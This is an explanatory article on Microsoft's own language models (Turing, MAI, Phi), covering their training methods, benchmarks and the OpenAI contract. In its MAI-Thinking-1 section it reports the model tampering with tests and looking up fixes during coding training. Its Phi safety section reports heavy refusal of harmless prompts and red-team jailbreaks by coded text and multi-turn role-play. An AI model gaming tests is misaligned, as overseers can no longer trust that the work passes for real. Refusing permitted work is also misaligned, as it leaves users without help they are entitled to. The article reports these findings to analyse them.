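# Microsoft's in-house AI models after Turing: Microsoft AI, the MAI models and Phi

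## From the Turing models to the first MAI models, 2020 to 2025

Microsoft has trained its own large language models in two separate periods. In 2020 and 2021 it announced two under the name Turing, each the largest of its kind at the time. For the next few years it built its AI products mainly on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Microsoft had begun investing in OpenAI in 2019. In March 2024 Microsoft formed a division called Microsoft AI, which since 2025 has released models whose names begin with MAI. Microsoft Research, an older part of the company, began a separate line of small models called Phi in 2023.

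A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts to improve these predictions. A model with more parameters can learn more but costs more to train and run. In pre-training, the first and usually the longest stage, the model works through billions or trillions of tokens. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but hasn't been trained to answer questions, reason or refuse requests. Developers train the model to do these things in later stages, called post-training.

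In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have many parameters but use only a small share of them for each token.

### The Turing models

Project Turing was an applied group that worked deep learning into Bing, Office and Xbox. Saurabh Tiwary founded it in 2015, according to *Dr. Saurabh Tiwary*, a profile from Microsoft's venture fund, M12. Its first very large model, in February 2020, had 17 billion parameters. Models above about 1.3 billion parameters did not then fit on a single GPU, the type of chip used for training, according to Microsoft's *Turing-NLG*, so the engineers used Nvidia software to split the model across four. Microsoft's own training library, DeepSpeed, let them run the job on 256 GPUs instead of the 1,024 that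 Nvidia's software alone would have needed. The published settings were 300,000 steps, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, which comes to about 157 billion tokens. Microsoft let a small group of academics try a private demo.

OpenAI's GPT-3 passed Turing-NLG within months, with 175 billion parameters. Microsoft and Nvidia followed in October 2021 with Megatron-Turing NLG, a dense model with 530 billion parameters. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained it in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*. Each parameter takes 20 bytes of memory during training, because the machine has to hold the parameter, the correction that training computes for it, and the running averages behind that correction. The whole model therefore needed more than 10 terabytes, and each GPU had only 80 gigabytes. So they split each layer across the eight GPUs of one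 server and spread the layers over 35 servers, which passed their results from one to the next. They then ran many copies of this 280-GPU arrangement in parallel, each on different text.

The team trained Megatron-Turing NLG 530B on Nvidia's Selene supercomputer, not Microsoft's own cloud. According to Microsoft's announcement, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, the training data was 270 billion tokens of web pages, books, papers and code. At the fastest speed the team measured, 44.4 seconds a step on 3,360 GPUs, training would take about five weeks. The usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives a total of roughly 9 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOPs), the standard measure of training compute.

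Half a token per parameter is very little. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that developers were training their largest models on far too little text for their size. Megatron-Turing led comparable models on most of the tests that Microsoft chose, but its scores were uneven. Given a few examples, it correctly guessed the last word of a passage 87% of the time. Given no examples, it correctly judged whether a word meant the same thing in two sentences 48.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

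### Why Microsoft relied on OpenAI

Microsoft chose OpenAI before it released Turing-NLG, so the choice was not a result of giving up on its own models after two attempts. In June 2019, eight months before Turing-NLG, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and to Bill Gates. The exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), later became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott had looked into how Microsoft compared with Google at training models and "got very, very worried". Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce BERT-large, a Google model of 340 million parameters, because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Scott thought the company was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella replied that this was why he wanted "to do this".

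Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that same year (Confino, 2024), followed by a further $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023 (Quartz, 2026). In May 2026, Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI about what the money bought. It included an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology (OpenAI kept the right to sell its own), the right to place 20 full-time Microsoft employees inside OpenAI, and a say in major decisions that affected the business (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

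Microsoft therefore developed the Turing models alongside the partnership. Luis Vargas, a Megatron-Turing contributor who reported to Scott, claimed a larger role for them. In a farewell post quoted by Data Center Dynamics, Vargas credited the in-house models with "setting the basis for the partnership with OpenAI". This was a departing executive's assessment of their own work, and Scott had argued in the 2019 email that Microsoft had no such basis. Microsoft has not explained why it trained no larger successor to Megatron-Turing. The most likely reason is that the licence already gave it better models than it could soon have made.

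Nadella was uneasy about the arrangement well before Microsoft changed it. In an April 2022 email, which Musk's lawyer presented to the jury, he feared that Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. In the 1980s, IBM built the personal computer and left the operating system to Microsoft. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* treats this fear as the origin of the later in-house models. It may have been, but Microsoft made its largest investment in OpenAI nine months after the email and created the new division more than a year after that.

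### What became of the Turing team

The Turing team lasted longer than its best-known models, at least for a while. Microsoft last edited the main text of its *Project Turing* page (2020) in November 2021, a month after announcing Megatron-Turing. But Xia Song, a co-author of that model and the most senior person on the project's people list, was still leading a Turing team when Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, already existed. An undated biography on the project's site places the team in the Microsoft 365 organisation, which makes Word and Outlook, and calls the Turing models "widely adopted across Microsoft products".

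CRN's *Google Cloud Nabs AWS, Microsoft Copilot Execs To Lead AI* reported that Google Cloud had hired Tiwary, by then a Microsoft Copilot executive, in 2024. Vargas left the same year to found a startup. The people behind DeepSpeed went mostly to the data company Snowflake, which has staff pages for three co-authors of the Megatron-Turing paper, *Yuxiong He*, *Samyam Rajbhandari* and *Reza Yazdani*, and for two co-founders of DeepSpeed, *Jeff Rasley* and *Olatunji (Tunji) Ruwase*.

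DeepSpeed is open source and still in use; in 2025, Snowflake's researchers used it to build a method for training on very long texts. There is no public sign that Microsoft AI inherited it. According to Systems Analysis Wiki's *MAI (Microsoft)*, a secondary source, the division used its own training system, YOLO, for MAI-Thinking-1, its main language model of 2026. Microsoft has not said whether anyone from the Turing team joined Microsoft AI, or whether any Turing data or code went into an MAI model. The new division's known leaders came from outside the company.

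### Microsoft AI and the reported MAI-1

Microsoft announced the Microsoft AI division on 19 March 2024 and put Mustafa Suleyman in charge. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and then Inflection AI, a startup that made its own language models and a chatbot named Pi. Karén Simonyan, Inflection's chief scientist, joined him, along with most of the startup's staff. The division took over Copilot and Microsoft's other consumer AI products. Mikhail Parakhin, an executive whose work the change affected, soon stepped aside, Thurrott reported in *Mikhail Parakhin Steps Aside in the Wake of Microsoft AI Reorg*.

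Microsoft did not buy Inflection, which carried on as a company with a new chief executive. Press reports at the time said Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Regulators asked whether the deal was in effect a merger. In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the hiring and the licence together counted as a merger it had power to review, but it cleared the deal because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition.

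The first news of a large model from the new division came in May 2024, when The Information reported, and The Verge repeated, that Microsoft was training MAI-1, a model with roughly 500 billion parameters, under Suleyman's supervision. The Information's sources said it was not an Inflection model, though it might draw on Inflection's training data and techniques. Scott responded on LinkedIn that this was hardly news. He said Microsoft built the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its frontier models, and had also been making its own models for years, some with names like Turing and MAI.

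Scott's post is about the only place where a Microsoft executive mentioned Turing and MAI together, and it connects them only as models the company makes. It did not confirm MAI-1's size or purpose. Microsoft has never published a model under exactly that name, and MAI-1-preview, which it released for testing in August 2025, may or may not be the same model. The name suggests a link, but fifteen months is a long time in this field, and Microsoft gave no size for the later model to compare with the 500 billion parameters reported for MAI-1. The press also used the name MAI-2 for a project in between. A profile of Nadella, quoted by the commentator Siegler, describes MAI-2 as a bid for "maximum cost efficiency" and as less intelligent than OpenAI's best models. Microsoft released no language model of that name in 2025.

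### The releases of 2025

The first public model with the MAI prefix, MAI-DS-R1, appeared in spring 2025. It is a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, that Microsoft trained further. The original avoids or slants its answers on some subjects, notably those that are politically sensitive in China. Microsoft's additional training used about 350,000 examples in several languages covering such subjects, and about 110,000 safety examples from a public dataset. According to Systems Analysis Wiki, Microsoft reported that the resulting model answered 99.3% of the prompts in Microsoft's own test of blocked topics and reasoned about as well as the original. That figure measures how often the model answered, not whether its answers were accurate or fair. Microsoft published the model's weights (its trained parameters) for anyone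 to download, but has kept the later MAI language models closed.

On 28 August 2025, Microsoft AI introduced two models it had built itself. One, MAI-Voice-1, turns text into speech. According to Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission*, it can produce a minute of audio in under a second on a single GPU, and Microsoft was already using it to voice Copilot's daily news summaries and podcasts.

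The other was MAI-1-preview, a mixture of experts for everyday questions. Microsoft AI called it the division's "first foundation model trained end-to-end", meaning that the division did both the pre-training and the post-training. Its design also departs from the Turing line. In 2022 Smith and colleagues defended their dense model because they doubted that mixtures of experts would use their parameters as well or generalise as far.

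Microsoft said it trained MAI-1-preview on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. It did not publish the model's weights, total or active parameter count, number of layers, maximum input length, or number of training tokens. It also did not say how long the GPUs ran, so their number alone is little guide to the training compute. For scale, if each H100 sustained 40% of its rated speed, 15,000 of them would complete the entire training of Megatron-Turing in about two days.

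There is little outside evidence of the model's ability. Microsoft put it on LMArena, a public site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and at launch it ranked 13th for text. That is respectable for a new team's first attempt, but well short of the models Microsoft could already license from OpenAI. These votes record which answers people prefer and are weak evidence of hard reasoning or factual accuracy. Microsoft planned a modest role for the model, in "certain text use cases within Copilot", and said it would also keep using partners' and open-source models.

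MAI-Image-1, an image generator, followed on 13 October. Microsoft reported that the model had entered the top ten of LMArena's image ranking, and later added it to Bing Image Creator. On 23 October, Microsoft named another in-house model, MAI-Vision-1, in a Copilot announcement. According to Systems Analysis Wiki, Microsoft had still not published a technical description of MAI-Vision-1 by July 2026.

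### What the OpenAI contract allowed

Despite its money and data centres, Microsoft took until August 2025 to show a mid-ranking model, a delay Suleyman attributed to its contract with OpenAI. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that the contract barred Microsoft from pursuing its own research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and capped the size of any model Microsoft could train. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told them.

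Nobody has published the size of the cap, so outsiders can't tell how much it restricted Microsoft or whether MAI-1-preview came close to it. Goldman and Kahn explain the unit as calculations per second, which measures a machine's speed, but a cap on training makes sense only as a total number of FLOPs, which is presumably what the contract used. Suleyman also had an interest in attributing the delay to the contract. Still, his account is consistent with the official announcement of the revised agreement on 28 October (Microsoft, 2025), which lists among the changes that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties".

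Under the old contract, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also ended once OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI alone could decide when that was. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI early on the basis of one impressive model. The October 2025 revision addressed this, and Microsoft (2026) announced further changes on 27 April 2026.

| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
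| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Exclusive, with no rights to technology after AGI | Exclusive until AGI; runs to 2032 and includes models made after AGI | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Not allowed, with a cap on training compute | Allowed; compute limits only if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology for it | No change announced |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI alone | OpenAI declares it, an independent panel verifies it | No change announced |
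| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | In force | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue to 2030 whatever the state of the technology, up to a total cap |
| Where OpenAI can buy computing | Microsoft has right of first refusal | Microsoft gives up that right | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |

Under the October text, Microsoft kept its rights to the architecture, weights and fine-tuning code of OpenAI's models, so the MAI models did not have to be as good as OpenAI's for Microsoft's products to work. The remaining compute limits applied only to AGI work that used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft described those limits as far above anything then in use, so they cannot have mattered much at the time, but they gave Microsoft AI a longer-term reason to build without OpenAI's help.

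Microsoft also gave up its exclusive licence in April 2026. In the same amendment, it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue and ensured that a declaration of AGI would not affect OpenAI's payments to it. Those terms have some value regardless of how good Microsoft's own models are, so The Next Web goes too far in arguing that giving up the licence makes sense only if Microsoft had alternatives by then. The two businesses remain closely tied. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI brought it $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its total.

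### The Superintelligence Team

On 6 November 2025, nine days after the revised agreement gave Microsoft its new freedom, Microsoft AI announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, led by Suleyman with Simonyan as chief scientist. Its stated goal was "humanist superintelligence", Suleyman's term for very advanced AI that stays in the service of people. The team included researchers Microsoft had hired from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

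Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft AI had been working towards "self-sufficiency" for about a year, while Microsoft negotiated to keep its early access to OpenAI's best models. He would not say how many GPUs the team had, and expected the company to take several years to be fully on a path to the frontier of AI research.

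## The Phi small models, 2023 to 2026

While Microsoft built its products on OpenAI's large models, a group in Microsoft Research was testing whether better-chosen training text could make up for a model's smaller size. The group began with phi-1, a model that writes short Python programs. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Textbooks Are All You Need* that most code on the web teaches very little, because much of it only makes sense alongside other files, or just sets constants and lays out buttons. They thought a model, like a student, would learn faster from text as clear, self-contained and balanced as a good textbook.

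### How phi-1 learned from textbooks

The group started with 35 million samples of Python code and programming questions, about 35 billion tokens. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, rate about 100,000 of the samples for their educational value to a beginner. They then trained a classifier to predict the ratings with much less compute, and used it to filter the full set down to about 6 billion tokens.

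GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, generated up to another billion tokens of textbook passages. Repeatedly requesting a Python textbook produces nearly the same book, so the group varied the topic and the intended reader. GPT-3.5 also generated about 880,000 short exercises with solutions. The group pre-trained phi-1 on the filtered code and the textbooks, then trained it further on the exercises.

The resulting model had 1.3 billion parameters and took about four days to train on eight GPUs. It solved 50.6% of the 164 small Python problems in HumanEval on its first attempt. GPT-3.5 scored 47%, and StarCoder, an open model 12 times the size of phi-1, scored 33.6%. Filtering alone improved results, as a 350-million-parameter version scored 12.2% after training on unfiltered code and 17.7% after a shorter run on filtered code. The exercises helped far more, raising the full-size model's score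 from 29% to 50.6%.

### From phi-1 to Phi-4

Microsoft applied the method to everyday reasoning in a second model of the same size, phi-1.5. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that phi-1.5, trained without web text, roughly matched open models five to ten times its size on nearly all the tests.

Phi-3 followed in April 2024, in sizes from 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest, Phi-3-mini, fits in 1.8 gigabytes after compression and runs on an iPhone 14. Microsoft trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens, first mostly filtered web pages and then a mix of the best of those pages and synthetic text. According to *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), the team removed facts that might be useful to a very large model, such as the result of one day's Premier League football match, to leave a small model more room for reasoning. Phi-3-mini scored 69% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many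 subjects, compared with 71% for GPT-3.5.

Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with almost the same 14-billion-parameter design as the largest Phi-3, but with rebuilt training data. Of roughly 10 trillion training tokens, 40% were synthetic and 15% were web pages that a language model had rewritten. The rest was filtered web text (15%), code (20%), and books, papers and similar sources (10%). The model went through the synthetic text about 14 times but the filtered web text only about once.

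Training Phi-4 took about 8 × 10^23 FLOPs, by the same rule of thumb used for Megatron-Turing NLG. Megatron-Turing took nearly the same amount, though it had 38 times as many parameters. Phi-4 needs relatively little compute to run, but training it took 1,920 H100 GPUs 21 days, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

The team made 50 kinds of synthetic data, totalling about 400 billion tokens before repetition. Each kind began with "seeds", either questions from websites or passages rich in reasoning. To judge a question's difficulty, they had a model answer it several times. They dropped questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or unclear if none did. For the rest, they used the majority answer as the solution. A language model then turned the seeds into exercises and discussions, criticised its own drafts and revised them. For code, the team also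 took existing programs and had a model write the request each would answer.

Abdin and colleagues give a good reason why text generated by a language model might be better training data than human writing. Someone who has solved a maths problem may write the answer first and the working after it. A model trained on this has to predict the answer before it has seen any working. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the steps in its text are easier for another model to follow.

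Synthetic text was no substitute for the web, though. An experimental model that learned only from synthetic text beat the largest Phi-3 on most tests but did 14.8 points worse on trivia questions, so the team kept some web pages for their facts. (Microsoft AI later took the opposite approach and excluded synthetic text from the pre-training of its own models.)

GPT-4o, the larger OpenAI model that served as Phi-4's teacher, wrote much of this data. Abdin and colleagues compared the two, along with the cheaper GPT-4o mini:

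| Test | What it measures | Phi-4 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 56.1 | 40.9 | 50.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 80.4 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 84.8 | 81.8 | 88.1 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 82.6 | 86.2 | 90.6 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 63.0 | 80.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 3.0 | 9.9 | 39.4 |
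| PhiBench | The Phi team's own unpublished questions | 56.2 | 58.7 | 72.4 |

Phi-4 beat its teacher in science and mathematics, which copying alone would not easily explain. It lost on everything else in the table.

### Pivotal token search

Part of Phi-4's strength in mathematics came from a new way of making data for direct preference optimization. In this kind of post-training, the model gets a preferred and a rejected answer to the same request, and training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. The trouble with using whole answers is that a few tokens often decide whether a solution succeeds. A correct answer may also contain a bad choice that the model happened to recover from, and training would then reward the bad choice too. Pivotal token search finds the tokens that matter:

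1. Take a question with a known answer, and a full response that the model wrote. Use only questions that the model gets right between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard ones.
2. Cut the response at some point, have the model finish it many times from there, and check the endings. The share of correct endings is the chance of success at that point.
3. Compare the chance at the start and end of the response. If it has changed by more than a set amount, split the response in two and repeat the comparison on each part, until the change comes down to a single token.
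4. Turn that token into a preference pair.

Suppose the question is an equation with fractions, and the model has written "We can solve this by". From there, 40 of 100 attempts reach the right answer. If the next token is "cross", the start of "cross-multiplying", 80 of 100 do, so this token is pivotal. If the next token is "multiplying" instead, only 20 of 100 do. The training example is then the question and the unfinished sentence, with "cross" as the preferred next token and "multiplying" as the rejected one. Both methods are mathematically valid, but this model is more reliable with cross-multiplying.

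The search can miss tokens when one raises the chance of a correct answer and another soon lowers it, because the changes cancel out. Even so, Phi-4 scored higher with this stage than without it, at 56.1 instead of 52.4 on GPQA and 80.4 instead of 77.6 on MATH.

### Phi-4-reasoning

In April 2025, Microsoft released versions of Phi-4 that write out long reasoning before they answer. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, 2025) chose questions at the edge of what Phi-4 could already do and had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write the reasoning and answers. They then made Phi-4-reasoning by distillation, training Phi-4 on these 1.4 million examples, which contained 8.3 billion distinct tokens.

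Microsoft then used reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems to make Phi-4-reasoning-plus. For each problem, the model wrote eight answers, which were scored mostly by simple rules. A correct answer earned full marks unless it was extremely long. A short wrong answer lost more marks than a long one, which pushed the model to work longer on problems it was getting wrong.

On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, this short stage of reinforcement learning raised the score from 63.1% to 78.0%. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.4%, and the teacher, o3-mini, scored 82.5%. Coding did not improve, which is unsurprising because the training problems included no coding. The AIME has only 30 questions, and Abdin and colleagues found that a model's five-run average could shift by 5 to 10 points from one set of runs to the next. They averaged 50 runs, so the gain is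 probably real, but many published comparisons on this test are not very reliable.

### Contamination and training for the test

The main objection to Phi is that its benchmark scores may exaggerate its ability. The test questions may have been in the training data (contamination), or the developers may have used so much test-like material in training that high scores are weak evidence of ability on other tasks. Synthetic data makes contamination harder to rule out, because a model that generates it can reword problems from a benchmark it was trained on, and a search for matching text won't find the reworded versions.

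Gunasekar and colleagues tested for contamination by removing exercises that resembled HumanEval problems in meaning and structure, then retraining phi-1. In the most aggressive version, they removed 354,000 of the 880,000 exercises. Its HumanEval score fell from 50.6% to 45.1%, still above the 41.5% that StarCoder scored with a helpful prompt. They concluded that contamination did not explain the result.

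The detailed figures are less favourable to phi-1. On the 48 problems with no close match among the exercises, the original phi-1 solved 29.2% and StarCoder 31.2%, so phi-1's whole lead came from problems that resembled its exercises. A separate team also wrote 50 unusual new problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Gunasekar and colleagues call phi-1's score on these "significantly higher" than StarCoder's, but the scores were 52% and 51%. Matching a model 12 times larger on unfamiliar problems is still impressive, though it is a smaller achievement than the headline score suggests.

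The evidence for Phi-4 is better. The team compared the model's training text with 20 benchmarks and removed passages that shared too many seven-word runs with a test question, or a single 13-word run that wasn't a common phrase. They admit that this misses rephrased questions, so they also tested Phi-4 on the November 2024 AMC, a set of American school mathematics competitions. These took place after the team had collected all the training data, so Phi-4 can't have memorised the questions. The three candidates for the final model all averaged above 89 points out of 150, and Phi-4 beat much larger models. The 2025 AIME likewise came out after the team had finalised the data for Phi-4-reasoning.

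These tests are good evidence against contamination, at least in mathematics, but not against training for the test. More than half of the roughly 250,000 pairs in the pivotal-token stage came from multiple-choice questions, the format of GPQA and MMLU. On PhiBench, which the team wrote from scratch, Phi-4 scored 16 points below GPT-4o and slightly below GPT-4o mini. The team used PhiBench to guide Phi-4's development, so if anything it should favour Phi-4. Most likely, Phi-4 is good at exam-style mathematics and science, but its best public scores overstate how well it does on other tasks.

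### Weak factual recall

The developers concede that small models can't store many facts. Phi-4 scored 3.0 on SimpleQA, down from 7.6 for the largest Phi-3, partly because the team trained it to decline questions it would usually get wrong, and the scoring gives little credit for that. A model that guesses every time and is right on 6% of questions scores higher than one that is right on 3%, wrong on 3% and declines the rest, though most users would prefer the second. Still, Phi-4 stores very few obscure facts, and it sometimes invents a biography for a plausible name. Access to a search engine would help, but Abdin and colleagues don't expect it to eliminate such inventions.

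### Safety training

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes the "break-fix" cycle Microsoft used to train Phi-3 for safety. The developers assembled examples of safe answers, trained the model on them and ran automated tests. They then passed the best versions to Microsoft's AI Red Team, which worked independently. The red team posed as ordinary users who ask directly for harmful content and as more skilled users who use coded text, published jailbreaks or requests that escalate over several messages. The developers made new training examples from the failures and repeated the cycle several times.

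Harmful answers to the red team's prompts fell by 75% on average. The reduction against new attacks was probably smaller, because the team's findings had also shaped the training. The drawback was that Phi-3 also refused many harmless prompts. In a public test, the 7-billion-parameter version refused 96.5% of harmful prompts and 26.4% of harmless ones, compared with 81.5% and 2.4% for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, resisted common jailbreaks, but in role-play over several messages it still produced hate speech, fake news and violent content in all four languages that the red team tried.

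The red team spent two weeks on Phi-4 and found behaviour much like Phi-3's, with several risky responses that the developers then trained against. For Phi-4-reasoning, the developers gave o3-mini detailed safety guidelines when it wrote the training examples, then removed the guidelines before training so that Phi-4-reasoning would learn the behaviour itself. Phi-4-reasoning often repeats versions of the guidelines in its reasoning, and how this affects safety is an open question.

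### The line since 2025

Microsoft expanded the Phi-4 family in early 2025 with Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and Phi-4-multimodal, which also takes images and speech, according to MSPoweruser's *Phi-4-mini, Microsoft's new next-gen small model, has finally arrived*. Phi-4-mini-reasoning came out in April with the larger reasoning models. A faster version followed, which Windows Central covered in *Microsoft's new 'flash' reasoning AI model ships with a hybrid architecture*. In 2026, Microsoft Research released Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, an open model that reasons about images as well as text. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft trained it on about 200 billion tokens of mixed text and images, a fifth of what its competitors needed.

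The Phi team has changed since phi-1. Sébastien Bubeck, one of the best-known Phi researchers, left for OpenAI in October 2024. Ronen Eldan, Yuanzhi Li and Yin Tat Lee, who worked on both phi-1 and Phi-4, are not on Phi-4-reasoning's author list, though that doesn't prove they left Microsoft. Eight of phi-1's 19 authors are on the list. It is alphabetical and gives a shared address, so it doesn't show who led the work, and it isn't publicly clear who runs the Phi line now.

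Phi has clearer links to the Turing work than the MAI models do. Gunasekar and colleagues trained phi-1 with DeepSpeed, the library also used to train the Turing models. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) thanks "the Turing team for their ongoing technical collaboration" in its acknowledgements, so a team of that name was still active then. Neither link shows that any Turing model or data went into Phi.

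Phi is now losing its place in Microsoft's own products. On 19 November 2026, Microsoft replaced Phi-4-mini with Aion Instruct, an open model with 2.3 billion parameters, as the built-in model in its Edge browser (Faisal, *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*, 2026). A Taiwanese newspaper reports that a version of Aion will also replace Phi Silica, the Phi model in Windows, with the change planned for late January 2027 (自由時報, *微軟Windows本機AI將換新模型 參數減少近4成、輸入容量增至9倍*, 2026). The new name suggests a separate line, though Aion may draw on Phi's data or staff. Phi continues as a family of open research models, but its 2026 release was still numbered 4, more than a year after Phi-4 first appeared.

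## MAI-Thinking-1 and the models that followed, 2026

Microsoft AI published very little about how it built MAI-1-preview, but far more about MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model, which it released on 2 June 2026 with a technical report of more than 100 pages. The report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, covers the model's design, training and some experiments that went wrong, but omits the full list of datasets.

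### The base model

MAI-Thinking-1 was developed from MAI-Base-1, a mixture-of-experts model with 962 billion parameters in 78 layers. Every second layer contains 512 sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through 8 of them, while the layers in between are dense. Each token therefore uses only 34.7 billion parameters, about a fifteenth as many as in Megatron-Turing NLG. To reduce the computation needed for long texts, five out of every six layers attend only to the last 512 tokens, and the sixth attends to all the preceding text.

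Microsoft pre-trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, slightly over half of them code, using 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. It then "mid-trained" the model on a further 3.55 trillion tokens, with a larger share of science and mathematics and longer passages. The longer passages raised the maximum input from about 16,000 tokens to 256,000.

Applying the rule of thumb used for Megatron-Turing to MAI-Base-1's active parameters gives 6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion, or about 7 × 10^24 FLOPs, before any reinforcement learning. This is roughly eight times Megatron-Turing's total. The ratio of training data to model size grew much more, from half a token per parameter for Megatron-Turing to nearly 1,000 tokens per active parameter for MAI-Base-1. Microsoft says the GPUs ran at about 20% of their rated speed, so the training would have taken around three weeks.

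Microsoft AI wrote its training software, YOLO, from scratch, but some of the methods date from the Turing period. YOLO has its own version of ZeRO, the DeepSpeed technique that splits the training state among the GPUs instead of storing a full copy on each. To remove near-duplicate documents, the team used settings from Smith and colleagues' paper on Megatron-Turing. Any laboratory could have taken both from the published papers, so they are weak evidence of a link between Microsoft AI and the Turing team. The model uses OpenAI's public tokenizer, which suited Microsoft's existing tools.

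### The scaling ladder

A change that helps a small model often helps a large one less, or not at all. Microsoft AI therefore tested its ideas on a "scaling ladder", a series of models with the same proportions but different sizes, starting at 365 million active parameters. Within a test, every model gets the same number of tokens per active parameter. The team fits a curve through the results for its current design:

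L = A × C^(−α) + E

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, and C is the training compute. E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. A and α set the height of the curve and how fast it falls. Suppose a new design reaches a loss L′ with compute C′. The team uses the curve to find how much compute the old design would need to reach L′, then divides that by C′ to get the efficiency gain. A gain of 1.3 means the old design would need 30% more compute to reach the same loss.

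The calculation can also use training time instead of FLOPs, which can change the decision. One design with experts in every layer had a gain of 1.03 in FLOPs but only 0.82 in time, so the team kept its alternating layers. The improvements between the first version trained on GB200 GPUs and MAI-Base-1 gave a combined gain of 1.69.

Results from small models still misled the team at least once. The team compared two candidate mixes of training data, one heavy in science and one heavy in code. Models with 5 billion active parameters predicted science text better when trained on the science-heavy mix, as expected. In a model with 23 billion active parameters trained on about 20 trillion tokens, the science-heavy mix was ahead early on, but the code-heavy mix overtook it about halfway through training. The team attributes this to two repetitive science sources, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy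 mix and 0.3% of the other. These sources probably helped the small models but contained too little new information for the larger one. The team then began checking how each mix performed as models grew, not just which did better at one size.

### Learning to reason

Microsoft AI had never trained MAI-Base-1 on another model's reasoning, so the model had to develop its own by trial and error. For this, Microsoft AI used a version of group relative policy optimization, a method from DeepSeek. The model writes 128 answers to the same question, and each receives a reward. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

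With four answers and rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes every token of the two correct answers more likely and every token of the two wrong ones less likely. If all four were correct, there would be no difference in reward to learn from. The team therefore kept only questions that the model got right between 10% and 80% of the time.

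Long training of this kind can fail if the model settles on one way of answering and stops trying others, or if its choices become so random that training breaks down. Entropy measures how spread out those choices are. The method already limits how far training can raise the probability of a token in a good answer, and Microsoft made that limit adjustable. It loosens when entropy falls below a target, so that unlikely tokens can rise in probability faster, and tightens when entropy is too high. With the published settings, the limit ranges from 2.5 to 5 times the probability the token had when the model wrote the answer.

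Some training runs collapsed anyway, and the damage had often been building for many steps before it became visible, so going back to a recent saved copy didn't help. Instead, the team collected about a million successful reasoning traces from the run and trained a fresh copy of the mid-trained model on them. This "self-distillation" carried over what the model had learned but not the instability. It also let the team switch to a newer base model partway through. Traces from several late stages of a run worked better than traces from the last stage alone, possibly because they were more varied.

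The team trained three specialists in this way:

- **Science, mathematics and competitive programming.** This specialist had more than 5 million problems with answers that software or another model could check.
- **Software engineering and tool use.** The team began with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub and ended up with 265,617 usable tasks. In each, the model works on a copy of a real project and has to make failing tests pass without breaking others. The team caught it looking up the fix online, searching the project's history for it and tampering with the tests, and changed the environment to block each of these.
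- **Helpfulness and safety.** This one learned from human preferences, automatic checks and the judgements of other models.

Microsoft then trained a single model on answers from all three. A short final round of reinforcement learning improved its safety and style. This round included some science and coding problems because the model's reasoning slowly got worse without them. The largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 GPUs, 4,096 of them to generate answers, so total training compute was above 7 × 10^24 FLOPs, perhaps well above.

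### How clean is the data?

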